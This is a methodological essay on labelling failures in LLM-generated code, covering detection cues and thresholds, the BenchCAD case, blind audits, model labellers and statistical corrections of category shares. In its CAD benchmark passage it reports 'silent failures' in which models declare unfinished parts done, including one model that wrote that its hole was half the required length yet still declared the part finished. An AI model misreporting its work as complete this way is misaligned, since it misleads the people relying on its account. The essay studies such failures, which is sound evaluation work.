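Agreement is especially weak evidence if both labellers see an automatic suggestion first, as may have happened in BenchCAD's audit by its authors. For example, a detection cue might suggest the wrong category for 20 of 100 failures. If each labeller accepts every correct suggestion and independently notices and correctly replaces half of the wrong ones, then on average they both correct 5, both miss 5 and disagree on 10. Their agreement is 90%, but adjudicating the 10 disagreements leaves the 5 shared errors uncorrected.

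Labellers should therefore work without seeing the cue's suggestion, at least on a random sample, and the adjudicator should review some of the labels everyone agreed on. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion is even better. Filippelli and colleagues looked for such evidence on a small scale by adding advice based on each test's category to the bug descriptions for 11 failed tests. Seven of the new tests worked. They replaced all five tests that had a wrong input or assertion, but only two of the six that had a wrong API call.

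That gives the labels some support, but the researchers do not report what happened when they ran the tool again without advice, and some of the advice was specific enough to help regardless of the label. For a failed CAD edit labelled "wrong selector", someone can test the label more strictly by correcting only the selector and rebuilding the part. If the result matches the target, the selector caused the failure.

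## How do automatic detection cues work, and where should their thresholds sit?

Labelling failures by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues needed about 35 minutes for each one, and correcting a program to test its label takes longer. A script can apply detection cues to thousands of outputs in far less time. But the labels it proposes can be no better than the evidence it uses, and many cues depend on a threshold that someone must choose.

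### What a script can look at

The simplest cue is execution status, which records how far a program gets. *MIRAGE-CAD* (Zhan, 2026) applied five checks in a fixed order to model-written CAD programs. Each program had to parse as Python, run to the end, build a solid, pass the geometry software's validity check, and export a file in STEP, a standard format for exchanging solid models. The first check a program fails shows roughly where it went wrong. In one test of 2,500 programs, 94.5% parsed, 70.0% built a solid and 66.2% exported a file, so most of the programs that failed had parsed but never produced a solid to examine.

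A program can pass all five checks and still build the wrong part, so execution status is useful for sorting crashes but gives almost no information about failures in programs that run. Zhan's system first computes a set of numbers that represents how to construct the part. In a test on 500 parts, Zhan replaced each part's numbers with those of another part. The share of programs that built a solid fell only from 71.4% to 68.6%, but the median shape error, measured as a squared distance between surfaces, rose from 2.84 to 22.11 mm².

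For crashes, the error text gives more detail. In the first section's example, the call to a nonexistent `.max` method produces the message `'list' object has no attribute 'max'`. If the variable had been `None`, the message would have started with `'NoneType' object has no attribute`, which often means that an earlier step returned nothing. A script can tell the two apart by matching the text, but it has to check for the `NoneType` message first, because the shorter phrase "object has no attribute" appears in both. A list of text patterns therefore needs a fixed order, for the same reason that overlapping categories need a precedence rule. It also needs occasional updates, because a new version of Python or a library can reword its messages.

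If the program runs but gives a wrong result, a script can measure the result. For a CAD part, this might be the volume, the depth of a hole or the IoU with the target. The choice of measure can change which output looks worse. Zhan compared two impaired versions of the system on 151 parts, one without information about the part's size and one with the wrong construction numbers. The version without size information had the larger median surface distance (49.28 against 22.08 mm²), but it did better (0.051 against 0.027) on a score that counts surface points close to the target, where closeness is relative to the part's size.

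Other cues come from reading the code without running it. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) looks for code that seems correct in its own file but contradicts the rest of the project. For example, a generated Python file might read a setting with `os.environ["API_KEY"]`, which crashes if the setting does not exist. The paper's script finds all such lines, skips those with a fallback or an error handler, and searches the project's configuration files for the remaining settings. It reports a fault for any setting not declared there, though this could be a false alarm if the server supplies the setting another way.

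Mothukuri and Parizi applied detectors for eight categories of fault to 336 outputs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. They found 67 faults in six of the categories. Type checkers, test suites, security scanners and simple text patterns missed 65 of them (97%). That percentage covers only faults that the new detectors found, so the number that every method missed is unknown.

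One of the two detectors that found nothing shows how thresholds can interfere with each other. It looks for web addresses in an application that lack the login check protecting similar addresses. It considers only groups of at least four addresses, and it reports a missing check only if at least 90% of the group has the check. With one unprotected address, a group of four reaches only 75%, and a group needs at least ten addresses to reach 90%, so the minimum of four has no effect.

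This detector also found nothing in 43 real projects written largely by AI. Mothukuri and Parizi suggest that most of these projects apply login checks to the whole application, which leaves no inconsistency to find. That may be the main reason, but the detector would also have missed a single unprotected address in any group of four to nine.

### Rules that identify suspects

A script can also compare the generated code with the original or with a reference solution. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents on 100 tasks from 29 large software projects. Each task starts from a real feature proposal, and the agent has to work out which parts of the project to change. The best of the 28 model and harness combinations tested solved 14% of the tasks.

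They sorted the failures into 24 modes. Fixed rules detect 18 of these from the agent's log and its edits. The other six concern misunderstood requirements and poor plans, which a rule cannot easily recognise, so a language model judges them without seeing the reference solution or whether the attempt passed. Several of the rules depend on which files the agent read and edited:

| What the agent did | Failure mode the rule suggests |
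|---|---|
| Neither read nor edited a file that the reference solution changes | Missed a relevant file |
| Read such a file but left it unchanged | Omitted a relevant change |
| Edited only some of the files that the reference solution changes | Missed context in other modules |
| Edited all of them but failed the tests | Wrote an incorrect patch |

Peng and colleagues call a match "only a suspect candidate". This caution is sensible because the reference solution is only one way to build the feature. An agent that puts a new function in a different file can match any of the first three rows without having made a mistake, and the benchmark's tests are designed to allow such differences.

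When a failure has several suspects, each gets a weight of 1 for high confidence or 0.6 for medium confidence, and low-confidence suspects are dropped. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, so a failure with one high-confidence and one medium-confidence suspect counts as 0.625 of the first mode and 0.375 of the second. For the 18 rule-based modes, the rule that matched also sets the confidence level, so the weighting adds no independent evidence that the rule was right.

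Missing context in other modules was by far the largest failure mode, accounting for an average of 30 of the roughly 93 failures analysed for each agent. However, the reference solutions change 65 files on average, so even a good attempt is likely to leave some of those files unchanged. One way to test the rule would be to run it on successful attempts. If they match it nearly as often as failed ones do, the rule mostly measures how far agents depart from the human solution rather than why they fail.

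Peng and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, in which they added a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces to the task, both taken from the reference solution. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code then solved 34% of the tasks, up from 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 25%, up from 3%. Finding the right places to edit seems to be a serious obstacle, although the interface descriptions may account for part of the gain.

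### BenchCAD's numerical cues

Zhang and colleagues give a cue for each of BenchCAD's eight error categories. Five cues include numbers, but the number for F07 (incomplete update) only rules out a perfect match: the intersection over union (IoU) between the model's part and the target must level off below 1.0 across attempts. The table shows the other four numeric cues.

| Code | Numerical condition | Other conditions |
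|---|---|---|
| F01, wrong value | IoU of at least 0.9 | The output differs from the target by a single number |
| F03, wrong placement | IoU of at least 0.95 | There is a small shift relative to the target |
| F06, almost no change | IoU minus the original part's IoU is below 0.005 | None |
| F08, compositional mismatch | IoU between 0.4 and 0.95 | The program runs, and the edit is in the style of T5, a rebuild of several blocks |

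The remaining three cues are described only in words. For F02 (wrong instance), for example, the IoU has to move "markedly" above or below its starting value, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how far.

The score ranges overlap. On a T5 edit, a score of 0.92 fits both F01 and F08, and on any edit a score of 0.97 fits both F01 and F03. The other conditions are meant to separate these failure modes, but one output can meet the conditions for two of them. If a program drills a hole at x = 32 when the target has it at x = 30, the output has both a single wrong number and a small shift.

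The formula for F06 has a different problem. Zhang and colleagues print a signed difference, not an absolute one, so any edit that makes the part worse gives a negative number and meets the condition. The paper may be missing the absolute-value bars, but restoring them would not fully fix this. In the earlier example, a 100 × 100 × 10 mm plate needs a 20 mm hole through its centre, and the unedited plate has an IoU of 0.969 with the target.

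| What the model returns | IoU | Change in IoU | Numerical conditions met (leaving out F07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plate unchanged | 0.969 | 0 | F01, F03, F06 |
| A central hole 18 mm wide | 0.994 | +0.025 | F01, F03 |
| The right hole, 2 mm off-centre | 0.992 | +0.023 | F01, F03 |
| The right hole, 8 mm off-centre | 0.968 | −0.0002 | F01, F03, F06 |
| The right hole, near a corner | 0.937 | −0.031 | F01, F08, and F06 as printed |

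Taking the absolute value would correctly remove F06 from the last row, but it would not help with the hole that is 8 mm off-centre. About half of that hole overlaps the correct one, so the improvement and the damage almost cancel out, and the IoU barely changes even though the plate has a new hole. A better cue for "almost no change" would compare the output directly with the original part. Their IoU is 1 for the unchanged plate and 0.969 for any of the plates with a 20 mm hole.

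All five outputs meet the numerical condition for F01, including the plate that the model left unchanged. An IoU of at least 0.9 is no evidence that the model did anything right when the original part already scores 0.969.

The same threshold can also be too strict. In the earlier example of a cylinder whose radius should grow from 4.5 to 5.85, a model that writes 5.6 gets an IoU of 0.916 and meets the condition for F01. A model that writes 5.5 gets 0.884 and does not, although it has made the same kind of mistake.

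Some of this comes from using the same IoU threshold for every edit. If the original part scored 0.5, a model that reaches 0.9 has closed 80% of the gap to a perfect match. If the original scored 0.85, the model has closed only a third of it, and if the original scored 0.94, the model has made the part worse. Thresholds on the share of the gap closed, which BenchCAD already calculates for its accuracy score, would mean the same thing for every edit, but they still would not distinguish a wrong size from a wrong position.

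### Case 167

We can test these cues on the motor cap from the second section, which Zhang and colleagues call Case 167. The cap has a wide flange with a raised section, or boss, on top. The instruction is to make a central through-cut with a 20 mm radius "through the flange". The original part has an IoU of 0.941 with the target. Three of the four models tested cut the hole before adding the boss, which then covered it. Their parts were identical, with an IoU of 0.961.

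That sounds nearly perfect, but the models closed only about a third of the gap:

(0.961 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) = 0.34.

According to the dimensions in the program, they removed about 8,100 mm³ from the flange and left about 13,100 mm³ in the boss that they should also have removed.

Zhang and colleagues label this failure F08, but it does not fit their cue for F08. The score is above the upper limit of 0.95, and the edit does not look like a T5 rebuild. The correct program adds one line that cuts a cylinder out of the finished part, and their own example of a T4 edit is drilling a hole through a part. The score does meet the numerical conditions for F01 and F03, which are both in L1, the lowest capability layer. A script that used only the IoU could therefore have put this failure in L1 instead of L4, the highest layer, where F08 belongs.

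The label must have come from someone who read the code, or from rules that differ from the published ones. If an auditor overruled the cue, the audit worked as intended. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models treated an operation on the solid built so far as if it would also cut through anything added later, which no IoU score could have revealed. But readers cannot reproduce the published labels by applying the published cues, and a single case does not show how often the labels and cues disagree.

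A careful labeller might also have marked the task as unclear. The instruction mentions only the flange, and the paper's program listing marks the flange and the boss as separate pieces. The three models followed the instruction literally, although "through-cut" does suggest a hole all the way through the part. Raising F08's upper limit to 0.97 would make its numerical range match the label, but it wouldn't settle whether the label is right.

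A more specific measurement, the length of the hole, would easily separate the two parts. The hole is 30.3 mm long in the target and 19.9 mm long in the models' version. Looking for a measurement like this is usually worthwhile before adjusting a threshold on a general score.

### How to test a cue

Evaluators can test a cue by comparing its proposals with hand labels:

1. They draw a random sample of failing outputs, including outputs that the cue does not flag.
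2. People label the sample from the code and the results, without seeing the cue's proposals or the scores behind them.
3. For each category, the team calculates precision, the share of flagged outputs that the labellers also put in the category, and recall, the share of the labellers' cases that the cue flags.
4. The team chooses the threshold on one part of the sample and calculates both figures again on the rest.
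5. It moves the threshold up and down and reports how much the results change. This is a threshold sweep.

Suppose a team tests the proposed cue for "almost no change", which flags an output if its IoU with the original part exceeds a threshold. The team has 200 hand-labelled failures, 40 of which belong in the category. These counts are invented.

| Threshold | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
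|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 28 | 28 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.995 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 56 | 38 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 110 | 40 | 36% | 100% |

The best threshold depends on how the team will use the cue's proposals. If a person will check every proposal, 0.99 is a reasonable choice because it misses only two cases and leaves 56 outputs to inspect. If the proposals will be the final labels, the 18 false alarms at 0.99 are harder to accept, and 0.995 looks better. A team that wants clear examples for a bug report might choose 0.999.

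The row the team picks will tend to look slightly too good, because the team picked it for doing well on these particular failures. The figures therefore need recalculating on new failures, which should come from different tasks, not just different models. If one of the three identical motor caps helped to set a threshold and another helped to test it, the test would only confirm what the team already knew.

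Small samples also make recall estimates uncertain. If a cue detects 36 of 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 77% to 96%. For a rare category with five cases in the sample, the interval would be so wide that the team might do better to collect more examples before setting a threshold.

A cue's accuracy cannot be measured against labels from people who saw its suggestions. In the previous section's example, a cue was wrong about 20 of 100 failures, and a labeller who saw its suggestions corrected only 10 of those errors. Judged by that labeller's final labels, the cue would seem to be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. Recall can be even more misleading, because if the labeller looks for a category only among the outputs flagged for it, the cue will seem to have found every case.

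The cues helped produce BenchCAD's labels, so testing the cues against those labels would exaggerate their accuracy by an unknown amount. Zhang and colleagues report no precision or recall for any cue. A fair test would need a new, blind set of labels.

A threshold can also end up in the definition of a category. If a codebook defines "almost no change" as a change in IoU below 0.005, a cue with that threshold will be right by definition, so testing it won't measure how well it detects the failure. The definition has to describe the failure in terms that a person can judge without using the cue.

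Mothukuri and Parizi's study shows which parts of such a test are easy. They checked by hand all 20 faults that their detectors reported in four of the categories and confirmed every one. Precision was therefore perfect on these outputs, but the categories contain only 12, 3, 3 and 2 faults, too few to predict how each detector would do on new code. For the two larger categories, which contain the other 47 faults, they repeatedly removed patterns that caused false alarms until they were satisfied with the results, and they left an independent check to future work.

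They did not measure recall, which would have meant searching by hand through code in which the detectors had found nothing. They also ran the detectors on the 43 real projects and got 1,152 findings, 474 of them for packages that the project imports but does not declare. They report no precision for these, but they acknowledge one source of false alarms, which is that some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another. A project that correctly declares `PyYAML` and imports it as `yaml` can appear to be missing the declaration.

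### An audit of 122 geometric checks

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) ran several of these tests on their own checks in *Done Is Not Correct*. Their checks determine whether a part meets its specification, not which error category a failure belongs to, but both kinds of check can be tested in much the same way.

Rodrigues and colleagues' benchmark has 13 tasks, such as building a washer, a stepped shaft or an L-shaped bracket from a written description. Its 122 checks cover properties such as dimensions, volume, and the number and position of holes. Each check that compares a measurement has a published tolerance. Before grading any model, they confirmed that a reference solution to each task passed all of that task's checks.

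Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 attempts per setup. Rodrigues and colleagues focused mainly on silent failures, in which the model declares the part finished and the part is a valid solid but fails at least one check. When models wrote a program once and got no feedback, 22 of the 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. In a second setup, the harness measured each part, reported the measurements to the model, and accepted a claim that the part was finished only after the model had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 (3.2%).

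One of the five was a flanged bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose central hole stopped halfway through. The model wrote in its last message that the hole was half the required length, but still declared the part finished.

To test the checks, a mechanical engineer judged 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts. The engineer is one of the authors but wrote neither the tasks nor the grader. The sample contained all 56 valid parts that had failed a check and 25 randomly chosen parts that had passed. The following table is based on the published counts.

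| | Engineer: fail | Engineer: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks: fail | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Automatic checks: pass | 1 | 24 | 25 |

They agreed on 83% of the parts, with a kappa of 0.64. Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned the L-shaped bracket, because its description could mean a base depth of either 40 mm or 48 mm. Without that task, kappa rises to 0.87. Rodrigues and colleagues had aimed for at least 0.8 and acknowledge that the full sample missed it, but most of the disagreement came from this one unclear description and not from the measurements.

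If we take the engineer's judgement as correct, a failed check has a precision of 43 / 56 = 77%. Recall appears to be 43 / 44 = 98%, but the sample greatly inflates this figure because it includes every valid part that failed and only 25 of the 317 that passed. The one wrong verdict among those 25 passes scales to about 13 among all 317, which would lower recall to about 77%. That estimate depends on a single disputed bracket and could be far off, but any team that samples flagged outputs more heavily than the rest still has to make this adjustment before reporting recall.

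In the audit, the engineer passed 3 of the 18 parts outside the bracket task that the checks had counted as silent failures. Accepting those corrections would lower the silent-failure rates in the main result to 12.8% without feedback and 2.6% with it, so the difference between the two arrangements would remain.

Rodrigues and colleagues had already found checks that erred in the opposite direction, by passing faulty parts. Their original checks confirmed that a hole existed but did not measure its depth, and one model had made a plate 8 mm thick with four holes only 5 mm deep. They added checks on hole length, centre of mass and exact bolt-hole positions, among other things, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures that the original checks had missed.

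Finally, they ran a sweep in which they multiplied every tolerance by the same factor, from a quarter to four times the published width.

| Tolerances | Silent failures without feedback | Silent failures with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the published width | 33 | 17 |
| Half | 22 | 5 |
| As published | 22 | 5 |
| Double | 20 | 5 |
| Four times | 15 | 5 |

Halving the tolerances changed no verdicts. The published thresholds therefore lie in a gap, with the correct parts well inside them and most of the incorrect parts well outside. A threshold works well in such a gap because its exact value hardly matters. At a quarter of the published width, the checks started to reject parts that were right to the nearest millimetre but not to a fraction of a millimetre. At four times the width, they accepted 7 of the 22 parts that had failed without feedback. The arrangement with feedback had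 significantly fewer silent failures at every setting.

The sweep could not have exposed the plate with the shallow holes at any tolerance, because the grader never measured depth. Besides the sweep, which tests whether its thresholds matter, a team needs a blind audit to check whether it is measuring the right things.

For BenchCAD, a similar sweep would raise and lower the 0.9 and 0.95 limits and count how many proposed codes change. It should also count how many of those changes cross capability layers. F03 starts at the score where F08 stops, so on T5 edits, moving that boundary could shift failures between L1 and L4.

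## Can a language model do the labelling?

A detection cue finds only failures that someone has written a rule for. A language model can read the task and the program and suggest a category even when no score or error message reveals the fault. Model labellers do well on some kinds of failure and badly on others. They also tend to assign particular categories too often when they make mistakes, which distorts a chart of failures even when overall accuracy is high.

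### What the labeller receives

The usual prompt contains the task, the failing program, the execution evidence (such as an error message or a failed test) and the codebook. The model returns one or more categories with a reason for each. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave their labeller an agent's entire conversation and the correct answer. The labeller filled in a 15-item questionnaire, explaining each answer in one to three sentences.

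It is better to ask the labeller for a quotation from the program as well. If it puts the earlier `top_mean` program under "wrong selection", it should quote `scores.sort()` and explain that this line puts the lowest scores first. A script can check that the quoted line exists, and if it doesn't, that is a good reason to send the failure to a person. The label can still be wrong when the quotation is real.

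Some inputs can push the labeller towards a category whatever the program contains.

| Input | Reason to include it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome or expected answer | Shows what the program should have done | The labeller finds a fault even if the test was wrong |
| The grader's reasoning | May point to the fault | The labeller repeats the grader's mistake |
| A cue's proposed category | Narrows the search | Agreement with the cue no longer supports it |
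| Comments in the program | May show what the code is meant to do | A comment can claim that faulty code is correct |
| Name of the model that wrote it | None | The labeller relies on the model's reputation |

*UniACE* (2026), an evaluation of agents, gives its labeller the grader's reasoning, the agent's actions and the error message. *CocoaBench* (2026) gives its labeller the expected answer and instructs it to include a category even if the failure only partly matches. That instruction probably raises the count of every category. *CocoaBench* also shortens most of the agent's observations to a few hundred characters, which could remove the line that explains the failure.

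Irrelevant text can have a large effect on how a model judges code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and changed only the wording around them. Adding a distraction lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that comments claiming authority or correctness made judges more favourable to the code, and that larger models were not reliably more resistant. Both studies concern verdicts on quality, so they don't show how much the same text would change the error categories a model assigns.

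A team can measure this for its own labeller by changing one input at a time on a sample and counting the labels that change. It can also include some programs that passed their tests. If the labeller marks a third of those as "wrong value", it is probably overusing that category on the failures too.

### The study of 86,726 errors

Nogueira and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label an unusually large set of errors: 52,669 compilation errors and 34,057 runtime errors that seven models made in C, C++, Java and Rust. Their taxonomy has 14 categories for compilation errors and 15 for runtime errors, plus "other" for each. The labeller received the program, the error message and, for runtime errors, the test input that triggered the crash.

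To choose and test the labeller, two experts separately labelled 300 errors from each family, 75 per language, and then settled their disagreements. Their kappa for runtime errors was about 0.62. Compilation errors could have several labels, so agreement on them was measured with the Jaccard index (the number of labels both experts chose, divided by the number either chose), which was about 0.8.

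The researchers counted GPT-4.1-mini as right only if its labels matched the experts' exactly. Its accuracy was 0.84 to 0.91 for compilation errors and 0.81 to 0.91 for runtime errors, depending on the language. A version that reasoned step by step reached 0.92 in some cases, but the gains were small and they did not use it.

All these errors came with a diagnostic message. The study leaves out timeouts and wrong results because classifying them requires a judgement about what the program was meant to do. Its accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would assign BenchCAD's eight codes, which apply only to programs that ran.

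The labeller tended to choose "out of bounds" by mistake when it saw a segmentation fault, a crash that gives little information about its cause. It also overused that category in Rust, as these counts for the 75 hand-labelled runtime errors show. The counts were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Category | Experts | GPT-4.1-mini | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 14 | 22 | 14 |
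| Incorrect input processing | 28 | 20 | 19 |

The experts found twice as many input errors as out-of-bounds errors, but the labeller counted slightly more out-of-bounds errors than input errors. In the main results for Rust, it labelled 28.1% of runtime errors "out of bounds" and 22.2% "incorrect input processing".

Nogueira and colleagues checked the effect of such mistakes by multiplying each category's count by its precision and dividing by its recall. They report that this changed none of their overall trends. But for these two Rust categories, the same calculation gives about 18% and 31%, which reverses their order. The corrected figures are rough because they are based on only 14 and 28 hand-labelled cases, but the published order is uncertain too.

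The labeller also found only 13 of the 25 compilation errors that the experts had put under "other". The researchers take the small size of that category as evidence that their taxonomy covers nearly everything, but this result weakens that evidence.

GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the seven models whose errors it labelled. The 75 hand labels per language and error family come to about 11 per model, too few to show whether GPT-4.1-mini labelled its own errors differently. Some findings are still secure. Its precision and recall for missing imports in C++ were 98% and 95%, so labelling mistakes could not explain why nearly all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's C++ compilation errors were missing imports while GPT-oss:120b made almost no errors of that kind.

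### Where model labellers do well

Other checks also suggest that labellers do best when the evidence is explicit. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports precision and recall for each error code separately. The models did well on both for a few concrete codes, but their precision was close to zero for many others, mostly because they assigned errors that human experts had not.

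*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether models invent packages or functions when they write code. Its labeller agreed with human labels on the outcome of 94% of 138 responses (kappa 0.91). The labeller and the humans both called 42 of the responses hallucinations, but they agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of those, and the paper treats its results on type of behaviour as indicative.

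Some results for coding agents are better. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three people separately labelled the stage at which an agent's attempt failed, and the language model's kappa with them ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-4.1 correctly classified 26 of 32 failures and typically erred when several failure modes were present. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases where it was most confident and in 7 of the other 11, so its confidence was of some use in choosing which labels to check.

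These figures are easier to interpret alongside a measure of how well people agree with each other. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which studies agents on reasoning tasks, reports both. Two people had a kappa of 0.47 with each other, and the model had an average kappa of 0.54 with them. By that measure the model was as good as a second person, but many individual labels remained doubtful, whether a person or the model assigned them.

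### Blind checks and approved labels

In a blind check, a person labels the failure without seeing the model's label, and the team then compares the two. It is quicker to show the person the model's label and ask whether it is acceptable. This gives higher agreement even if the suggestion doesn't sway the person.

Suppose 70 of 100 failures have one obvious category and 30 could reasonably go in either of two. If the person and the model choose separately, they might agree on all 70 clear cases and half of the others, or 85% in total. If the person only has to accept or reject the model's choice, all 100 labels are acceptable and agreement is 100%. Agreement is higher because the question is easier, even though the model is no better at labelling.

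Seeing a model's suggested labels can also sway people's own choices. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them, and scoring the model against their labels significantly raised its measured performance. The suggestions didn't make them faster. The effect may be smaller for a missing import than for a theme in a conversation, but error categories such as "misunderstood the task" also leave room for interpretation.

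The evidence is mixed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. The trial was small, but it explains why teams are tempted to skip the blind check.

In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence for 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Two people separately reviewed each run and made the final decisions. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but some of that agreement may come from both having seen the model's draft.

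*Refusing the Impossible* used a partly blind method. The researchers labelled the 138 responses without seeing the model's answers, then re-examined every disagreement. The kappa of 0.91 is for the labels after that review. Like adjudication between two people, such a review can only raise agreement, so the kappa before it would be more informative.

### Correcting a category's share

Even an accurate labeller can badly misstate the size of a small category. The effect depends on two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of failures outside the category that the labeller correctly leaves out. Together they determine the share that the labeller reports:

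observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a labeller puts 12% of failures in a category and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is

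(0.12 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.7 = 2.9%.

In a pool of 1,000 failures, about 29 would belong to the category, and the labeller would find 23 of them. It would also wrongly include about 97 of the other 971. The correction can fix the total, but four fifths of the 120 failures the labeller put in the category would still be bad examples of it.

The corrected figure also depends heavily on the specificity. If the estimate of 0.9 comes from 100 hand-labelled failures outside the category, its 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. The corrected share is nearly 9% at the upper end and negative, which is impossible, at the lower end. The category could therefore be almost empty or three times as large as the corrected figure suggests.

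The hand labels have to be right as well. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied the correction to Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, which lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. The corrected educational share would have been 12.7% with only one annotator's labels as the reference and 24.0% with only the other's.

Finally, the formula cannot estimate how common a category is if the labeller never uses it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a labeller that reported no defects in one set of conversations, and points out that the true rate is unknown without separate human labels.

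### Several categories at once

When a labeller divides failures among several categories, each mislabelled failure lowers one category's count and raises another's. The correction therefore uses a confusion matrix, which shows how the labeller distributes the true cases of each category. Here is an invented example.

| True category | Labelled API misuse | Labelled wrong logic | Labelled incomplete |
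|---|---|---|---|
| API misuse | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong logic | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Incomplete | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Suppose the labeller marks 300 cases as API misuse, 480 as wrong logic and 220 as incomplete code. Each total gives an equation, which for API misuse is 0.9 × the true number of API cases + 0.2 × the true number of logic cases = 300. Solving the three equations gives true counts of 200, 600 and 200, respectively.

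This method assumes that the percentages in the matrix also hold for the failures the team wants to correct. It also needs enough hand-labelled cases of every true category. If the labeller treats two categories almost alike, their equations are almost the same, which makes the method unstable.

Multiplying by precision and dividing by recall is quicker but makes a stronger assumption, because precision depends on how common each category is. In this example, the precision for API misuse is 180 / 300 = 60%, and the quick method also gives 200. But suppose another model's failures are 60% API misuse, 20% wrong logic and 20% incomplete code. The labeller would report 58% API misuse, which the quick method would reduce to 39%, while the full matrix would give the correct 60%.

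Prediction-powered inference starts from the hand labels instead. A person labels a random sample of the failures, the model labels all of them, and the team calculates

share in the hand labels + λ × (model's share in the rest − model's share in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. Suppose people put 3% of a 300-failure sample in a category, while the model puts 13% of the same sample and 12% of the remaining failures in that category. With the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier example, the best λ is about 0.18, so the estimate is 3% + 0.18 × (12% − 13%) = 2.8%.

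This method doesn't need a separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity, but the hand-labelled sample has to be drawn at random from the same pool of failures that the result describes. How much the method helps depends on how accurate the model labeller is. In this example, even an unlimited number of model labels would add only as much precision as about 45 more hand labels. For a category that makes up 30% of failures, and a labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, unlimited model labels would make the estimate from 300 hand labels as precise as one from nearly 1,400.

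### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The greatest danger is in comparing models. Suppose selector errors make up 20% of failures for both model A and model B. The labeller's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, perhaps because B's code is in a less familiar style.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
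| Share the labeller reports | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Corrected with the average specificity of 0.9 | 14.3% | 25.7% | 11.4 points |

The shared correction makes the spurious difference larger, because it divides the labeller's 8-point error by 0.7, the denominator of the formula. A weaker labeller would make the denominator smaller and enlarge the difference even more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data. Mistral Large judged whether two models had answered biology questions correctly, and it was much worse at assessing Gemma 3 12B's answers than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero.

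Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference, with separate hand labels for each model, gave the right direction but overestimated the difference at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the sum in the formula's denominator for each model, and weakening the conclusion if that sum is low or differs between models.

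An overall accuracy figure can hide such differences. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested a scorer that detects unsupported claims about things that don't exist. The scorer's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds of prompt. On matched cases, it showed a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference labels showed a 2.3-point difference. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the result shows that the disagreement between the two scorers varied across prompts, but not which scorer was right.

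Labelling errors can also hide a difference. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) sorted later changes to code by their purpose, such as fixing a fault. According to human labels, 28.1% of the changes to code written by agents under human supervision were fixes, compared with 21.1% for human code. The overall difference in purposes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and it was not significant when language models did the labelling, with kappas of about 0.7.

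### How many hand labels to keep

A reasonable starting point is to hand-label 300 randomly chosen failures blind for each model in the comparison. For a category that makes up 20% of failures, the hand labels alone give the share to within about 4.5 points. They also include about 60 true cases, so an observed sensitivity of 0.8 has an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.88. A category that makes up 5% of failures has only 15 cases, which widens the interval to 0.55 to 0.93.

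Detecting a difference in error rates takes more labels. Crayton had 48 labels per prompt, and the interval for his corrected difference ran from −15 to +20 points. He estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates, when the rates are around 20% to 30%, requires about 292 cases per group that do not belong to the category.

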